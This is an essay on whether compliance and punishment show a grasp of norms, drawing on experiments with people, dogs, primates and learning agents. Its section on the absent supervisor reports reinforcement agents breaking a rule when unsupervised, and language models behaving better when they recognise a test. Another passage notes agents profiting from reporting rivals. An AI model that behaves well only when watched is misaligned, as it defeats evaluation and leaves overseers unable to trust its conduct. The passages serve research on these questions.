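Such compliance is much weaker evidence that people grasped the rule as binding. Gächter and colleagues count as respect for rules any compliance that incentives, expectations and concern for others cannot explain. That compliance may include a real sense of duty, but also the effects of a childhood in which doing as one was told usually turned out well. A cached value for following instructions would make someone wait in all five cases. Gächter and colleagues also found that people prone to shame were somewhat more likely to follow the rule, so some may have waited to avoid feeling bad about themselves.

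Another difficulty is that participants may have waited to please the experimenter. Gächter and colleagues reply that a rule is by nature a demand on people, and that they wanted to study how people respond to such demands. The reply is fair if the question is whether people follow rules. But a participant who waits out of politeness, or because she assumes that the researchers have some purpose, need not think that the rule binds her.

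The researchers did not preregister their experiments (publish their plans and predictions beforehand), and the sums of money were small. But the main result does not depend on one laboratory or one task. In other researchers' experiments, the rule was to put balls into the lower-paying of two buckets. Across five countries, people followed it 56 per cent of the time.

### Changing compliance by brain stimulation

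Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013), in *Changing social norm compliance with noninvasive brain stimulation*, found that brain stimulation that made people respond more to outward punishment did not make them respond more to conscience. It might be expected to do both if conscience were simply a punisher that people carry around with them. The researchers passed a weak electric current through the scalp over the right lateral prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the right side of the forehead. Such a current makes the brain cells beneath an electrode more or less ready to fire.

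Scientific American's *Brain Stimulation Can Control Compliance with Social Norms* describes an experiment in which participants divided money with a partner. They gave 10 to 25 per cent on average when the partner could not punish them, and 40 to 50 per cent when the partner could punish an unfair division. When punishment was possible, a current that increased activity in a brain region raised the amounts people gave by about a third, and a current that reduced activity lowered them by nearly a quarter. When punishment was not possible, the currents had the opposite effects. In both cases, stimulation did not change what people thought was fair or how much punishment they expected.

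So a person's conduct can change even when her idea of the norm and the punishment she expects stay the same. The opposite effects also suggest that giving freely and giving under threat do not come from a single process. But they don't show that people who gave freely did so because they understood a norm. Ruff told Scientific American that increased activity made people more responsive to whether punishment was possible. That sounds like better planning, which would lead someone to give money when she could be punished for keeping it and to keep it when she couldn't. Voluntary giving could then be a habit that planning tends to override, or simple kindness.

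*Manipulation of Pro-Sociality and Rule-Following with Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (Gross, Emmerling and colleagues, 2018) separated kindness from obedience by using a rule with no moral content. Its 103 participants dragged balls into a blue or an orange box, and their choices earned or lost a few cents for themselves or for a stranger. For part of the time, they were given a rule to put every ball in one particular box, but nobody punished violations. Following the rule sometimes paid well and sometimes cost the participant or the stranger money.

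About a third of the participants followed the rule every time, whichever stimulation they received. The rest almost always followed it when it paid, but only 44 per cent of the time when it was costly. In the costly cases, people whose prefrontal activity the experimenters had reduced obeyed 52 per cent of the time, and people whose activity they had increased obeyed 32 per cent of the time. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who received sham stimulation, so it is unclear which type of stimulation caused the difference.

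Gross and colleagues concluded that the region helps people weigh a rule's costs and benefits against their own goals. When it is less active, people may follow rules more blindly, even when a rule takes money from a stranger for no reason. Some people therefore seem to comply without sanctions because they think less about what they are doing, and a Kantian probably wouldn't count this as acting from duty. The one-third of people who never deviated are better candidates for acting from duty, but Gross and colleagues suggest that they carry out a fixed pattern and notice no conflict between the rule and what they want.

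### Dogs and forbidden food

Animals can keep avoiding a punished act long after the punishment stops. Solomon's *Punishment* (1964) describes puppies that his laboratory had hit with a rolled-up newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets. In preliminary observations, puppies that later had only horsemeat would starve to death rather than eat it. They ate pellets eagerly whenever pellets were available.

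The puppies' persistence despite hunger does not by itself show a sense of obligation. Solomon also mentioned experiments in which a spider monkey saw a toy snake while it was eating, and the fright could lead it to starve itself. There was no rule against eating for the monkey to understand. In other experiments, cats and dogs that received a moderate electric shock while eating sometimes stopped eating in that setting permanently. A fright or a shock during eating can be enough to produce an avoidance that overrides hunger, so the puppies' restraint needs no further explanation.

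How long such avoidance lasts depends on details that have little to do with understanding a rule. Solomon reported that weak shocks suppress a rewarded action only for a while, and that strong ones can suppress it for good. Threatened children showed the reverse pattern, which suggests that their avoidance had a different source, although they were never punished. Solomon also stressed that even a very mild punishment can have lasting effects if the animal learns another way to get what it wants. The puppies had pellets during their training, and the Harvard children had four other toys, which may help explain why none of them played with the fifth under either threat.

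The timing of punishment also affects how long compliance lasts. In a later experiment, published in 1968, Solomon and his colleagues had a trainer hit puppies with a newspaper either as soon as they touched the forbidden meat or some seconds after they started eating it. All the puppies learned to leave the meat alone while he was there. The experimenters then left them hungry and alone with a dish of it. Puppies punished at once held out for days, while those punished after the longest delay, about 15 seconds, gave in within minutes. The puppies punished late also tended to look frightened after eating.

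This fits reward learning closely. A puppy hit as it reaches for the meat comes to dread reaching, while one hit in the middle of the meal comes to dread having eaten, which is too late to stop it from eating. All the puppies had been punished under the same rule, so the rule cannot explain why some resisted so much longer than others. Someone who saw only the puppies punished late might have said that they gave in to temptation and then felt guilty.

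Pet dogs with ordinary training often disobey when no one is watching them. In a study published in 2003, Josep Call and colleagues forbade twelve dogs to take a visible piece of food. The person who gave the order then either watched the dog, left the room, turned her back, played a computer game or closed her eyes. The dogs took less food when she was watching, and when they did take it in front of her, they approached it by a more roundabout route.

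The dogs were evidently responding to her attention, which is a sophisticated ability, but we would also expect this if the prohibition mattered to them only because of her. As with the macaques, either planning or separate cached values could explain the behavior. A dog that believed the food was forbidden might also be tempted, but its restraint should not depend so closely on whether a person's eyes are open.

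In a 2009 experiment with fourteen dogs, Alexandra Horowitz found that dogs showed no more of the "guilty look", such as averted eyes and flattened ears, when they had eaten a forbidden treat than when they hadn't. They showed more of it when their owners scolded them. Many owners see this look as guilt when their dogs have stolen food. In the experiment, each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. Horowitz then controlled whether the dog got the treat, and sometimes misinformed the owner about what had happened. Owners who believed that the dog had eaten it scolded the dog, and the others greeted it in a friendly way. The effect of scolding was strongest in dogs that hadn't eaten the treat.

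The guilty look that Horowitz studied is a response to an angry person, much as the low-ranking macaques bared their teeth when the dominant male came back. The look is therefore not good evidence of guilt, though most owners rely on it. Dogs might still feel guilt without showing it in this way.

### Artificial agents and the absent supervisor

Researchers can control whether a software agent is supervised and know exactly what it has to learn from. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) presents a set of small simulated worlds for testing whether agents behave as their designers intend. In one of them, an agent has to reach a goal and can take a shortcut across a forbidden square. It loses points for crossing the square only if a supervisor is present. The designers wanted the agent to go the long way whether or not it was supervised. Both of the standard learning programs they tried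 learned to go the long way under supervision and take the shortcut otherwise.

The programs could do this because the environment indicated whether the supervisor was present. Suppose the designers had hidden the supervisor's presence, made the penalty 30 points and had the supervisor there half the time. An agent would then lose 15 points on average by crossing, so one trained in the same way would always take a detour that lost it only a few points. It would look incorruptible, though its motives would be the same. Whether a reward learner breaks the rule when the supervisor leaves may therefore depend only on whether it can detect that the supervisor has left.

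For current language models, the nearest equivalent of a supervisor is often a test. Developers and outside evaluators reported in 2025 and 2026 that advanced models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that some mention it in the reasoning they write before answering. In several of these investigations, models behaved better when their reasoning identified the situation as a test. Some researchers also suppressed the internal activity that represents being tested, and in some cases the models then behaved badly more often. The size of the effect varies considerably between models and between kinds of test, and a model's written reasoning does not always accurately show what produced its answer.

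A model that acts differently when a situation looks like a test resembles the dogs that take food behind a person's back, and some of this behavior may well be the same thing. Training rewarded good conduct in situations that looked like tests, so the model may have learned to associate good conduct with them. A more innocent possibility is that the model takes the situation for fiction. Tests are often artificial stories, and someone who thinks a situation is fictional may reasonably act differently in it, as an actor does when stabbing a colleague on stage. The change in conduct is evidence of a lapse only if it depends on whether anyone is checking, not on whether anything real is at stake. Researchers can try to separate the two, for example by keeping a scenario equally realistic and varying only what the model learns about monitoring.

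Good conduct that persists outside tests is just as ambiguous. A developer normally fixes a language model's adjustable values before releasing it, so no reward or punishment changes them during an ordinary conversation. In that sense, all the model's everyday compliance comes after the reward has gone. Like the dog's estimate of −0.75, it persists because nothing is happening that would revise it.

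### How much persistence and lapses count

A lapse after the punisher leaves can be stronger evidence that a learner doesn't grasp a norm than continued compliance is that it does. Suppose 100 learners hold back while a punisher is present, 50 because they grasp a norm and 50 because of training alone. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second still comply after the punisher leaves. Then 40 of the 70 learners who comply grasp the norm, so seeing a learner comply should raise an observer's estimate that it grasps the norm only from 50 to 57 per cent. Of the 30 who lapse, 10 grasp the norm, so seeing a lapse should lower the estimate from 50 to 33 per cent.

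These percentages are invented, and the result depends mostly on how often training alone produces lasting compliance. If it did so only 20 per cent of the time, persistence would be good evidence and would raise the estimate to 80 per cent. Solomon's starving puppies and the monkey frightened by a toy snake are reasons to think that training alone can produce lasting compliance much more than 20 per cent of the time, at least in learners punished sharply at the right moment.

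Lapses also need interpretation, particularly in adults. Two in five people jumped the light even after thinking about the money, and they may have decided that they had no obligation to follow a stranger's pointless rule. Others take a rule seriously but break it because the temptation is too strong. A man who takes a newspaper from an unattended stand without paying, worries about it all evening and goes back with the money has lapsed, but he plainly feels obliged. The strongest evidence that a person or animal doesn't grasp a norm is a lapse that happens immediately, whenever the watcher looks away, with no sign of conflict before or after. The macaques that Mihailov describes come close to this pattern. Call's dogs partly fit it too, though nobody has given them a way to make amends.

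## Holding others to the rule

People usually mind when someone breaks a rule they take seriously, even if the breach does them no harm. A woman at the front of a bus queue loses nothing when a man pushes in behind her, but she may still tell him to go to the back. By contrast, a dog that leaves meat alone while its owner watches may not mind if another dog eats it. Many psychologists and philosophers treat an objection from someone unharmed by the breach as the clearest sign that the person grasps a norm.

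### Why an unharmed bystander matters

Suppose a man plays the trumpet at midnight and his neighbour complains. She may believe that nobody is allowed to play at that hour, or she may only want to sleep. Monsó and Moore contrast the remarks "I do not like your behavior" and "Your behavior is inappropriate", and an angry victim could mean either. But if a woman who lives too far away to hear the trumpet also objects, she can't be objecting because it kept her awake.

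*Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds* defines third-party punishment as harming someone for violating a norm when the violation did not directly affect the punisher. Retaliation by victims is easier to explain because it protects their own interests, and many animals do it. Brown-headed cowbirds, for example, lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and *Human and nonhuman norms* cites evidence that they destroy the whole nest if the hosts throw those eggs out. This behavior can be explained without supposing that cowbirds think the hosts did wrong.

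According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some researchers hold that a social norm cannot exist without third-party punishment. Schlingloff and Moore (2017) make the weaker claim that third-party punishment is the only adequate behavioural evidence of a norm, because no other behaviour shows whether an animal is responding to a broken norm or to a thwarted preference.

But bystanders may also feel sorry for the victim, find the act disgusting, or stand to gain if the offender stops. The argument is therefore strongest when the rule is arbitrary, the breach has no victim, and the bystander has nothing to gain.

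### Children and a puppet's mistakes

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) came close to these conditions in experiments with two- and three-year-olds. An adult taught each child a simple new game and played it with her. A puppet, worked by a second adult, then asked to join in and made a wrong move. In the control conditions, the puppet made the same move in a context where it was not a mistake. Children of both ages protested, criticised or tried to teach the puppet more often when the move was wrong, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. The movement itself can't explain the difference, since it was the same in the control conditions.

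In that study an adult had shown the children how to play, but Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) removed most of the teaching. Young three-year-olds watched an adult do something new with an object. She never used words such as "should" or said how things were done. The experimenters varied whether she behaved like a teacher towards the child, and whether she seemed to know the action already or to be making it up on the spot. If she seemed to know it already, the children treated the action as the right one and objected when the puppet did something else, whether or not she had behaved like a teacher.

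In a 2016 study by Schmidt and three colleagues, three-year-olds saw an adult perform a single action, and nothing in her words or behaviour suggested that a norm applied to it. The children still objected when a puppet acted differently. They were enforcing a rule they had apparently inferred from seeing one person act once. This is a broader tendency than the 2011 study found, since those children had needed some sign that the adult knew what she was doing.

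These results are hard to explain if a sense of obligation comes only from reward and punishment. A learned value changes only in response to outcomes, and there were none in these experiments. Nobody praised or scolded the adult for her action, so the children could not have learned its value by watching her, and they had not yet tried the alternative themselves. A learner that relied on reward for that particular action would have no reason to care what the puppet did.

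A defender of reward learning can reply that adults had praised the children for correcting others, and that the children carried this habit over to the puppet. The experiments do not rule this out. But to apply the habit, a child has to see the adult's action as an example of how things are done and the puppet's action as a departure from it. Past praise may explain why she speaks up, but not how she came to see the puppet's action as a mistake.

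Heyes offers a simpler explanation. People and other animals tend to like what they have met before, and unexpected events usually cause unpleasant arousal. So a child feels good and is friendly when someone does something familiar, but feels bad and is unfriendly when someone does something unfamiliar. Heyes suspects that much enforcement, in adults as well as children, involves nothing more than this. She points out that when experimenters used unrelated videos to change people's moods, happy people punished less than angry people.

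Familiarity alone does not fit the 2011 experiment well, because the children had seen the adult's action whether or not she seemed to know it. Heyes could answer that when an adult handles an object confidently, a child expects others to handle it the same way, so the puppet's behaviour is more surprising. That is possible and would explain a frown, but it explains less well why a child would tell the puppet how the game goes, since children do not usually correct something just because it surprises them.

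The protests are better evidence that children understand a standard than that they feel bound by it. Like Ginsborg's child who counts by twos, a girl who corrects the puppet may see a mistake without thinking that the puppet has let anyone down. Children also give up or risk almost nothing by objecting to a puppet.

Even younger children will punish, though in these cases there is a victim. Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, showed eight-month-olds figures on a screen. If an infant fixed her gaze on a figure, a stone fell and crushed it. Across five experiments with 120 infants, the infants used their gaze to punish figures that had behaved antisocially. Infants of that age have had little chance to earn praise for punishing wrongdoers, so the result counts against the idea that people must learn to punish through reward. It also weakens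 the link between punishment and norms, because an infant could look at an aggressor just because she dislikes it, without thinking of a rule.

### Chimpanzees, fish and monkeys

Riedl and colleagues (2012) let chimpanzees punish thieves by collapsing a tray, which kept the thief from reaching the stolen food. Dominant chimpanzees did this when their own food was stolen, but not when the food was stolen from another chimpanzee, even a relative.

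This is good evidence that chimpanzees do not readily punish on behalf of others, at least in that situation. It is weaker evidence that they have no view about theft, since a human bystander may disapprove of a pickpocket and keep quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports doubts about whether collapsing a tray covers the range of ways chimpanzees might punish. Westra and colleagues cite reports of third-party punishment among chimpanzees and vervet monkeys, and of "policing" among chimpanzees and pigtailed macaques, in which a bystander intervenes impartially in a conflict. But a macaque that breaks up a fight may only want the fighting to stop, and its impartiality suggests that it isn't blaming either side.

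Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues (2015) looked for a reaction that would require no effort or risk from the animals. They showed captive chimpanzees videos of chimpanzees killing an infant, adults fighting and a group hunting monkeys. The chimpanzees looked longest at the infanticide. Since chimpanzees are very tolerant of infants in their own group, the researchers suggested that the videos might violate a norm against harming infants. But the chimpanzees did not seem more agitated by the infanticide than by the other scenes. Animals look longer at whatever surprises or interests them, and an attack on an infant is rare, so the longer looking does not show that the chimpanzees thought the attack was wrong.

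Cleaner wrasse may provide the clearest case of third-party punishment in an animal. These fish eat parasites off larger "client" fish, but they prefer the client's mucus, and eating it harms the client. Male and female cleaners often work on a client together. Raihani and colleagues (2010) found that when the female eats the preferred food, the male chases her aggressively. The male counts as a third party because the client is the victim.

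However, the male has a personal reason to punish the female, as did the neighbour who complained about the trumpet. A client that has lost mucus tends to swim away, and the male loses his meal. If chasing the female makes her cheat less, he eats more. Past rewards or natural selection could therefore maintain the chasing even if the male has no idea that she has broken a rule.

Other evidence concerns animals that conform to local customs even when this disadvantages them. Van de Waal and colleagues (2013) taught groups of wild vervet monkeys to avoid either pink or blue corn by making that colour taste bitter. Months later they offered both colours untreated. Infants ate the colour their mothers ate, and males that moved to a group with the opposite preference switched to the local colour. Goldsborough and colleagues (2021) described two female chimpanzees introduced to a zoo group whose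 females had a tradition of walking with their arms crossed, which makes walking less efficient. One newcomer soon took up the habit, and some time later she seemed better integrated into the group than the other, who had not.

Schlingloff and Moore do not think that this kind of conformity shows a norm. A male vervet in a strange place could reasonably treat what the residents eat as a guide to what is good to eat, much as a tourist picks the crowded restaurant over the empty one. Psychologists call this informational conformity, and it needs no pressure from the group. Schlingloff and Moore would want to see the residents object when a newcomer ate the wrong corn, and no one has reported such an objection.

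Westra and colleagues reply that punishment is only one way for a community to maintain a norm. Its members might instead groom conformers more often, choose them as partners or let them rise in status, and mothers might steer their young towards the local habit. The chimpanzee who learned the cross-armed walk may have gained acceptance by doing so. With only two animals to compare, it is impossible to tell whether the walk helped her fit in or whether she learned it because she was the more sociable of the two.

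They also question whether people punish as readily as the sceptics assume. In economic experiments, people who had lost nothing gave up money to punish unfair players. But later work suggests that people may be less willing to do this than those experiments implied, and the amount of third-party punishment varies between cultures. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* uses the term "metanorms" for informal rules about how to enforce other norms, and treats their variation across societies as a sign that people can learn them. If a society teaches its members to leave punishment to the victim, a bystander's silence is weak evidence of whether she accepts the norm.

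This reply succeeds against the claim that norms require third-party punishment, but it does much less to show that animals have a sense of obligation. A chimpanzee who keeps a habit because it brings her more grooming is learning from reward. Sánchez (2024), in *Theory-Construction in Comparative Cognition*, complains that advocates of animal norms either describe only behaviour, and so offer no theory of the animals' minds, or credit the animals with thoughts about what ought to be without testing that hypothesis. The complaint is harsh, but neither the corn nor the cross-armed walk gives a reason to prefer such thoughts to simpler explanations.

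### Agents that earn points by punishing

Researchers can choose whether to reward artificial agents for punishing others, then see whether the agents enforce a rule. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) put eight agents at a time into a simulated world full of coloured berries. Each berry earned an agent 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and 100 time steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point for each later berry. Because of the delay, the agents had great difficulty learning which colour was poisonous.

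Each agent could also fire a beam at a neighbour, which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. Köster and colleagues compared three versions of this world. The first had no rules. In the second, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not, and anyone who shot a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third version added what the researchers call a "silly rule", which gave the same mark to agents that ate one of the harmless berries.

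In the version without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. In the other two versions, they first learned to stop shooting unmarked agents, then became good at shooting marked ones, and only after that learned to leave the taboo berries alone. This order makes sense given the scoring. Ignoring the poison, an agent gains 4 points by eating a taboo berry and loses 35 if it is shot, so eating the berry loses points on average once the chance of being shot exceeds 4 in 35, or about 11 per cent. The risk was too low to discourage eating until the other agents had learned to shoot accurately.

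The silly rule helped, although it made the agents waste effort on a harmless berry. With two taboos, the agents had more chances to practise punishing offenders, so they learned to punish sooner and avoided the poison better. For a period in the middle of training, groups with the silly rule earned more in total than groups with only the useful one.

Köster and colleagues then took single agents out of the group, stopped their learning, and put each one in a room with only one berry or one marked agent. The agents avoided the taboo berries even though nobody was there to shoot them. They also shot the marked agents, punishing them for breaches that had not harmed the shooter. A researcher who saw only this behavior might conclude that the agents had grasped a norm.

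A simpler explanation is that the agents learned to shoot anything of a certain colour because doing so earned 15 points. If the experimenters had marked agents at random, the same rewards would have taught the agents to shoot innocent ones. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, says that the researchers need not assume any ability to understand the concept of a rule. The researchers also supplied the rules, so the agents had no part in deciding what counted as an offence.

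Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let agents learn which acts to punish, without specifying any in advance. Each agent received a record of who had zapped whom and what the shooter had been looking at, and used it to train a classifier, a small network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees. An agent received a bonus for zapping when its classifier estimated the chance of punishment at a half or more, and a penalty for zapping when the estimate was below half. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice as large as the bonus.

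In one of their games, agents could replant berries in red, green or blue, and a colour grew faster the more of it there was. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as much from green. All of them did best if the group settled on one colour, but each preferred to eat while others planted. Groups with the classifier usually converged on a colour, and earned more than groups without it, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. In this game they punished more consistently, though not more overall, so agents lost reward by departing from whatever the group was doing.

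Some groups settled on blue, which none of their members preferred. A chance tendency to plant blue and zap idle agents early in training was enough to cause this. The classifiers learned the pattern, the bonus strengthened it, and the agents came to enforce it. Human groups also maintain customs that most members dislike. In these groups, no agent had to believe that the custom was right.

These agents come closer to the children than those in the berry world, because they learn from others what the group treats as an offence, and the bonus works like an inner motive to punish, similar to the intrinsic motive in Sripada and Stich's theory of norms. But the classifier only predicts what the group will punish. The agent's own compliance comes separately, from learning that being zapped is bad for it, and the design doesn't require it to judge its own planting by the standard it applies to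 others. A person who condemned queue-jumpers but pushed in whenever she could get away with it would usually be accused of hypocrisy, and a sense of obligation would make that accusation uncomfortable in a way the agents don't experience.

Making punishment unprofitable would immediately show that the agents in the berry world punish for reward. In the version with no marks, where shooting always lost points, they gave it up faster than in either of the others. This test would work less well on the agents with classifiers, whose bonus is internal, or on a child who simply enjoys telling others off. Continuing to enforce a rule at a loss shows that the enforcer has a motive other than outside reward, but that motive need not be respect for the rule.

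Newer work with language models faces the same difficulty. *NormGym* (2026) places a newcomer in a simulated community with a hidden norm, drawn from a set of 50. The newcomer must infer the norm from what the residents do and whom they sanction. This is a demanding test, but an agent could pass it without accepting the norm as binding. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), language models compete for a limited total reward, read the norms in their instructions, and can report one another. In the simplest version, a reported agent is removed and earns nothing more. An agent can therefore profit from reporting a rival whether or not the rival has broken a norm, so a true report may have the same motive as a false one. An agent's reports would be better evidence that it grasped the norm if it also reported agents it was not competing with, spared rivals who had done nothing wrong, and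 admitted its own breaches.

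## Whether it matters how the learner interprets a punishment

If past reward and punishment alone produce a sense of obligation, people who were rewarded and punished in the same way should feel the same obligations, however they interpreted the treatment. Suppose two girls each lose a sticker for interrupting their teacher. One thinks she may interrupt as long as she gives up a sticker each time, and the other thinks the teacher is telling her not to interrupt. If the teacher then gives each girl ten spare stickers, the first can interrupt and still have stickers left, but the second has no more reason to interrupt than before. The learning rule that explained the dog and the meat can't produce this difference by itself, because it takes into account only how good or bad an outcome was.

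### Praise as a signal

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues studied what people assume about a learner when they praise or scold it. In their main example, an owner wants her dog to walk along a garden path into the house without trampling the flowerbeds, and she gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. If he takes a biscuit to mean "that was right", he will work out the route and go in. But if he only wants biscuits, he can get more by walking forward, going back and walking forward again. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle, a sequence of steps that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain.

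Scolding the dog for wrong steps does not always remove the cycle. In the experiments, the garden was a square of nine tiles, with the path running up the left side and along the top to the house. Participants rated each step on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) through −0.5 (scolding) and 0.5 (praise) to 1 (treats). Suppose a teacher praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one. The dog takes three steps along the path, two down through the flowerbeds, and one out of them to where he started. Leaving the flowerbeds is correct, so he gets four praises and two scoldings, for a total of 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, and he can repeat the loop.

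In the first experiment, 39 people judged single steps by 24 different dogs, and 36 of them gave feedback that contained at least one such cycle. The result was much the same when the scale offered only words or only physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks. So people seem to use even physical punishments to communicate.

In the last set of experiments, people trained learning programs, shown on screen as dogs or as a four-year-old boy, to follow a path to a house. Some programs maximised reward, while others treated each reward or punishment as evidence of which behaviour the teacher wanted. People taught the second kind the whole task fairly easily. The reward-maximisers learned to stay on the path, but they tended to walk about on it collecting praise and never reach the house. They did learn the whole task from simulated teachers that praised only arrival at the house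 and scolded steps backwards or into the flowerbeds. The human teachers did not switch to this method when their own failed.

The same praise therefore taught different things to different learners. But the experiments studied how adults teach, and the learners were programs, so the results do not establish how children interpret praise. A child who only wanted as much praise as possible could put away a toy, take it out and put it away again. If children rarely keep doing this, it may be because they understand what the praise is for, or because their parents soon stop praising them.

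Understanding a punishment as a message is also different from feeling obligated. The second kind of program worked out what its teacher wanted and then did it because Ho and colleagues had designed it to, but a learner could understand the message and not care. The boy whom the bully beat knew exactly which street he was supposed to avoid, but he need not have felt obligated to avoid it.

### What people infer about the punisher

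The man who dreads the bully's street thinks the bully had no right to give the order. Experiments suggest that beliefs like this matter more generally in how people interpret punishments. *What people learn from punishment* describes an experiment in which people read about punishments in unfamiliar, invented societies. The researchers proposed that an observer infers how wrong the act was and, at the same time, what motivated the authority. A heavy punishment could mean that the act was very wrong, or that the authority was selfish or had something against the offender.

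What people conclude from a punishment should therefore depend on what they already believe. MIT's *Learning from punishment*, an account of research by Radkani and Saxe, reports that participants' initial beliefs about the authority and the act did affect how far they changed their minds after seeing the punishment. Someone who trusts a judge may conclude from a heavy sentence that an act is worse than she had thought, while someone who distrusts him may conclude only that he is harsh.

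The size of a punishment may matter less than its message. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates disapproval. These expectations may be wrong. The finding also doesn't rule out a reward-based explanation, since disapproval is unpleasant even when it does no other harm.

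Learners also have to work out which act brought the punishment, and this requires no idea of a norm. *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* describes a game in which one of two options sometimes summoned a spaceship that took a fifth of the player's points. As a group, players came to avoid that option. According to the study, those who did not had failed to connect their own choice with the attack. So defenders of reward learning already have to accept that it matters what the learner thinks caused a punishment. The dispute is about whether the learner must also see the punishment as deserved, or as a sign of what it ought to do.

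### Instructions when the payoffs change

Psychologists in the behaviourist tradition have run related experiments since the 1970s. They let some people discover by trial and error how to earn points, and tell others how. Then they change what earns points without warning, for example from pressing a key quickly to pressing it slowly. If behaviour depended only on its consequences, the two groups should adapt equally well.

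Kissi, Harte and colleagues (2020), in *The rule-based insensitivity effect*, reviewed 20 such studies of adults and found 11 that included a group without instructions. In all 11, the people with instructions were slower to give up behaviour that was no longer rewarded. This counts against the simplest reward theory, because people who faced the same consequences behaved differently depending on what they had been told. But none of the 11 studies checked whether the people without instructions had made up their own rules. Many probably had, as people do when a machine won't work. The experiments may therefore have compared people who were given a rule with people who had made one up, rather than with people who had no rule.

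Instructions can keep people from finding out that the payoffs have changed. Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986), in *Rule-Governed Behavior and Sensitivity to Changing Consequences of Responding*, had people move a light through a maze by pressing buttons, for points that gave them chances to win money. Every two minutes, the requirement switched between pressing many times and waiting at least six seconds between presses. Someone who has been told to press slowly may never press fast enough to learn that pressing fast is sometimes rewarded.

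To test whether this was the whole explanation, Hayes and colleagues used lights that meant "Go Fast" and "Go Slow" and later turned them off. Some people still followed the instructions after experiencing payoffs that would normally have changed their behaviour. Hayes and colleagues concluded that stating a rule adds consequences for following or not following it. Behaviourists call the resulting behaviour pliance, which *Ensuring Effective Public Health Communication* defines as rule-following controlled by consequences that come through other people. A participant might press slowly because people have usually been pleased with her for doing as they asked. Kissi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the effect is less likely when the experimenter is out of the room, which fits this explanation.

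Galizio (1979), in *Contingency-shaped and rule-governed behavior*, argued that people follow instructions because of their history of reinforcement. In his experiments, people could avoid losing money by responding often enough, and he gave them instructions that were sometimes false. They kept following false instructions as long as this cost them nothing, but stopped when it lost them money. People treat weather forecasts the same way, so this behavior is no evidence that they felt obliged to do as he said.

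Galizio's explanation is plausible for these tasks, but past rewards can't be the whole explanation. They may explain why a person does what instructions tell her, but to follow an instruction she has never heard before, she has to understand it. Her history could not have attached a value to pressing that particular button slowly. These experiments are good evidence that words change what people learn from the same payoffs. But the instructions were mostly advice about how to earn points, which Kant would have called hypothetical imperatives, so the experiments are poor evidence about obligation.

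### Acts that would be wrong without a rule

To ask children about obligation more directly, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues described a forbidden act and asked whether it would be all right if there were no rule against it. From the 1970s onwards, they found that young children usually said hitting another child would still be wrong, but acts such as calling a teacher by her first name would be fine if the school allowed them. Judith Smetana reported a similar difference in 1981 among children aged about two and a half to five.

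Adults scold children for both kinds of act. If children learned from this only that the acts have bad consequences for them, it would be odd if they thought that lifting the rule makes only one kind acceptable. Turiel's explanation is that children see for themselves that hitting hurts, and treat that as a reason not to hit, which no teacher can remove. On his view, a child can judge that she must not hit without relying on a rule somebody made, but she still needs to understand a standard that applies to her.

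A learning theorist can point out that hitting and breaking a classroom convention differ in more than the scolding that follows. A child who hits sees her victim cry, and adults tend to draw her attention to it, whereas a child who breaks a convention hears about order and manners. The child who hits may have learned an aversion to other children's crying, which would not go away if the school permitted hitting. But this aversion, like the aversion to sibling incest, would explain her own restraint better than her opinion that a child at another school ought not to hit.

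Later researchers questioned whether people sort acts as neatly as Turiel's early studies suggested. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias described harmless but offensive acts to people in Brazil and the United States. In one story, a family eats its pet dog after a car has killed it. Many participants, especially poorer ones, said such acts were wrong even where they were customary. In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and three colleagues found the reverse pattern for some harmful acts. More people accepted the whipping of a sailor in a story set centuries ago, when whipping was legal, than in one set in the present.

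A 2002 experiment by Shaun Nichols gives more support to theories based on feeling. He asked people about disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. They tended to say this would be wrong even if the host allowed it, much as children say about hitting. People who were easily disgusted were more likely to say so. A strong aversion may therefore make a rule seem independent of anyone's authority, though Nichols thought such judgments depend on both a rule and a feeling.

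The criticism weakens Turiel's claim that children everywhere divide norms into the same two kinds. It does less to weaken the more relevant point that people who have suffered similar disapproval for two acts can still differ about whether permission would make each act all right, and can give reasons for the difference. However, what they say in interviews may not be what restrains them when they are angry with another child.

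### Trained prohibitions in new situations

To test an animal in a similar way, a trainer would have to teach it a prohibition and then see how far it carried over. Suppose a dog has learned to leave one woman's sandwich alone. If it understood that the sandwich was hers, it should also leave alone her gloves and anything else it saw her put aside, but it should feel free to eat the sandwich after she throws it away. If it were only responding to resemblance, it would avoid other sandwiches, including its own, but not a pair of gloves. There is very little research of this kind, and no well-known experiment has shown an animal extending a prohibition in this way to new objects or new victims.

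A punished animal often cannot tell what it was punished for. A monkey that gets bitten beside a fig tree could learn to avoid the figs, the tree or the monkey that bit it. Ho and colleagues note that biologists expected many animals to teach one another by reward and punishment, but have found surprisingly little of it. They cite a suggestion by Raihani and colleagues that this ambiguity is part of the reason. A human parent can remove the ambiguity by saying "that's your brother's", if the child understands.

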